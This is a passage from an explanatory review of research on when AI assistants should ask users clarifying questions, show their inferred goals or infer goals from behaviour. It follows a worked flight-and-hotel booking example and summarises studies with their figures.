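Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a choice between flights. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to pick one of three new flights. Across all the tasks and several penalties for asking, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needs no tuned threshold, but somebody still has to decide how heavily to penalize a question relative to a bad result. It also relies on the model's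 own probabilities, so the model won't ask a question if it is confident in a wrong guess about Ana.

### Acting first and being corrected

An assistant can also learn by acting and letting the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts any correction the user might make afterwards as part of the value of acting.

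In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. For Ana, this approach would suit a draft itinerary, which she can correct at no cost, but not a nonrefundable ticket.

The researchers also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. The examples seem to explain that lead, because without them REVOIR only matched that agent, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

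More reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce this behaviour. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer in the factual test, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

### When to ask

An answer becomes less useful as the assistant commits to a course of action. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it at a fixed point in the agent's work. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

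| What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (what to produce) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input (which data to use) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent of the work is done by the first or second action. An agent that has misunderstood the goal therefore has very little time to find out. There were few tasks, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

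The results were different for constraints, where even late clarification helped. In a set of programming tasks, success was 0.81 when the agent learned of a missing constraint after 10 per cent of the work, 0.68 when it learned after 90 per cent, and 0.56 when it never learned. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. If Ana's assistant discovers late that it should have asked about her budget, it should still ask.

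Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude, which is late for a question about the goal. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh, because every task had something missing.

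Asking at once isn't always best either, since the answer may already be in Ana's calendar or email. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

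*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

Suppose there is an even chance that Ana's records explain the 18:00 limit, and that a search would find the explanation 80 per cent of the time if it is there. The first search has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 13 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 3 per cent chance. The assistant should therefore search once or twice and then ask.

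The model treats notifying the user, having her answer and delay as separate drawbacks. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. Ana's assistant could send its question and then compare hotels. If it found the answer in her calendar first, it could withdraw the question, and she would have lost only the moment it took to notice the message.

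Delay can be worse than interruption when seats are selling. Delay also matters when one person supervises several agents, since an unnecessary question from one can hold up a necessary question from another. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that answers are always correct and that the agent knows *p* and *α*, but an assistant would have to estimate both values.

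Asking works best when the assistant already has doubts. It could ask whether "around six" was a strict limit, or whether €900 was still right for three nights. It wouldn't ask about a date it had confidently misread. It might ask about the shared bathrooms, but only if it noticed them in the hotel's description and suspected Ana would mind.

### Showing the goals

If the assistant displays its record, Ana can correct things it never doubted. Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, built a chat interface that does this. After each message from the user, a language model separate from the one in the chat works through three steps:

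1. It infers goals from the message, which may be questions, requests, offers or suggestions.
2. It merges them with the existing list by combining similar goals, replacing those that the new message contradicts, and keeping the rest.
3. It evaluates whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal.

The results appear as coloured symbols under the messages, and clicking on one shows an explanation and the words it is based on. A side panel shows how the goals have changed. Ana would see 10 May replace 11 May there, and she could see if the new date had replaced her return date by mistake.

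The researchers tested OnGoal with 20 people, ten of whom used an ordinary chat with a fixed list of goals and no evaluations. Each participant had to get a language model to write an article for two bosses with conflicting demands, such as conversational language for one and formal for the other. Participants who used OnGoal rated the effort of reviewing their goals at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 in the ordinary chat, and reported lower mental demand.

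Participants did not appear to achieve more with OnGoal. Replies met an average of 3.7 of the six goals with it and 3.8 without it, by the system's own evaluation. Participants mostly divided their time differently, although the paper's summary says they spent less time. The average times for reading, evaluating and reviewing during the task add up to 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it.

The study also provides little evidence about correcting a record. The researchers supplied the six goals and locked them, so participants never had to notice when the system inferred a goal wrongly. The only evidence on accuracy is the participants' ratings, which averaged 4.1 out of 5 for inferring goals and 2.9 for evaluating replies.

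Showing an evaluation can also influence the user. Participants agreed with the system's evaluations more often when they could see them. One changed an answer from "no" to "yes" after reading the system's evidence. The participant may have been correcting a mistake or trusting the system too much, and the study had no independent ratings to distinguish the two.

### Reading a goal back

The planning interface by Fouilhé and colleagues turns a user's words into temporal-logic formulas and can translate each formula back into plain language for the user to check. In one example, a user asks for parcel p2 to be delivered before parcel p0, and the system restates the request as "p0 is not delivered to lopez until p2 is delivered to jones".

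The user never mentioned Lopez or Jones, so the reply reveals the destinations as well as the order of delivery. The model took the destinations from the rest of the planning task. A similar reply could show Ana that "around six" had become "no flight that lands after 18:00".

Users can also add goals after seeing a sample plan, which might help them include wishes they didn't think of at the start, such as a private bathroom.

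The study in which people planned a family's afternoon tested neither feature, because the goal translator was off and participants couldn't add goals or see the sample plans. The researchers compared two ways of asking about conflicts between goals: free conversation with a language model and choosing from set questions. Average scores were 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though people found the conversation more helpful. Users in an earlier pilot had struggled to think of questions, so the final version suggested some. These made up 61.7 per cent of the questions in the conversation group, a sign that an empty text box isn't enough to get people to examine a plan.

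### Do people notice mistakes?

Studies suggest that people reviewing AI plans often trust a plan because it looks sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could intervene in the plan, the execution or both.

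Participants' involvement helped to repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution. But it didn't make their trust match the agent's performance, and He and colleagues think plausible plans misled people when the agent was wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort, made participants less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse, so letting users edit a record risks adding errors to a correct one.

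How an interface asks for a review can matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

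The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Users found the what-if exercise more helpful, so their opinions are a poor guide to which design works. These were writing tasks, and the effect may differ for a record as short as Ana's.

Ana's assistant could apply the idea by pointing out what it has assumed. It could write, "I've assumed that 18:00 still applies now that you're arriving on the 10th," instead of showing the whole record with an "Is this right?" button. She is more likely to notice the problem in that sentence than in a list of seven correct-looking lines.

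A display is good for revealing misread and outdated values, and a sample plan may reveal a missing wish. A display interrupts Ana less than a question if she can look when she likes, but then she may not look before the assistant pays. If she has to approve every change, she may start approving them without reading.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Ana also gives the assistant evidence without being asked. Suppose she opens the list of flights and saves one that lands at 21:00. She would be less likely to do that if she needed to arrive by 18:00.

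In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' notation, the assistant updates its probabilities by

*b*ₜ(*θ*) ∝ *b*ₜ₋₁(*θ*) × *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *θ*),

where *θ* is a possible goal, *b*ₜ₋₁(*θ*) is its probability before the latest evidence, *a*ₜ is what the user has just said or done, and *s*ₜ₋₁ is the situation in which she did it. The assistant multiplies each goal's old probability by how likely that goal made her action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

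| What Ana wants | Probability before | Chance that she would save this flight | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 is firm | 70% | 10% | 0.07 | 32% |
| 18:00 is soft | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 68% |

The later flight is now the better guess, with an expected loss of about €64. Before the new evidence, the best guess had an expected loss of €45, so asking is now more valuable. Since booking the later flight would also break the recorded limit, the assistant should ask.

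The result depends heavily on the third column. If Ana would save a late flight 30 per cent of the time even with a firm limit, perhaps to compare prices, the chance that her limit is firm would fall only to 58 per cent.

One way to estimate such figures is inverse planning, which reverses ordinary planning by starting with a person's actions and working back to the goals that would make them sensible. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) combined this with the person's instructions in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. If Ana said "find me something cheaper" while looking at evening flights, both her words and her actions would count as evidence of her goal.

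REVOIR, which Zhi-Xuan also worked on, applies the update to goals written in ordinary language. Nobody can list every such goal, so a language model proposes a few (five in the factual test) and scores how well each fits the conversation. It can drop old candidates and add new ones as the conversation continues.

Inference takes almost none of Ana's time, and it can reveal a change she hasn't announced. If she starts looking at cheaper hotels, for example, she may no longer want to spend the full €900. But the assistant has to observe what she does, which she may not like, and she can't correct a conclusion she never sees. It would be safer to keep inferred goals out of the record until she confirms them.

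### When the true goal isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidate goals it is given. If the true goal isn't one of them, more evidence can make the assistant increasingly confident in a wrong one.

Suppose Ana really needs to reach her hotel before reception closes at 22:00, so she looks at flights that land around 19:00 or 20:00. The assistant considers only two possibilities, that 18:00 is firm or that her arrival time doesn't matter. It gives each of these searches a 10 per cent chance under the first and 20 per cent under the second, and treats the searches as independent. After six searches, it is 96 per cent sure that the time doesn't matter, so it prefers the flight that lands at 21:00, which could leave her locked out of her hotel.

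The assistant calculates the value of asking her from the same two candidates, so that calculation doesn't protect her here. It now expects to lose only about €7 by booking the later flight without asking, which is less than the €10 cost of asking. It would still check with her only because of the rule against breaking a recorded limit.

Both candidates predict her behaviour badly, which is a warning sign. Even under the better one, six such searches in a row have a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. The assistant could watch for this by adding a third candidate, "something else", with a prior probability of 10 per cent. If the assistant assumed an even chance of each search under that candidate, the probability of "something else" would reach 99 per cent after the six searches. The even chance is a guess, though, and a higher figure would cause more false alarms.

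A language model that keeps proposing new candidates may also come up with the hotel reception, especially if it has read the hotel's page. If it doesn't, the question's wording matters. "Is 18:00 a firm limit?" allows only the answers the assistant has anticipated, and Ana could truthfully say no. "Does it matter when you land on the 10th, and why?" takes her a little longer to answer but lets her mention the reception.
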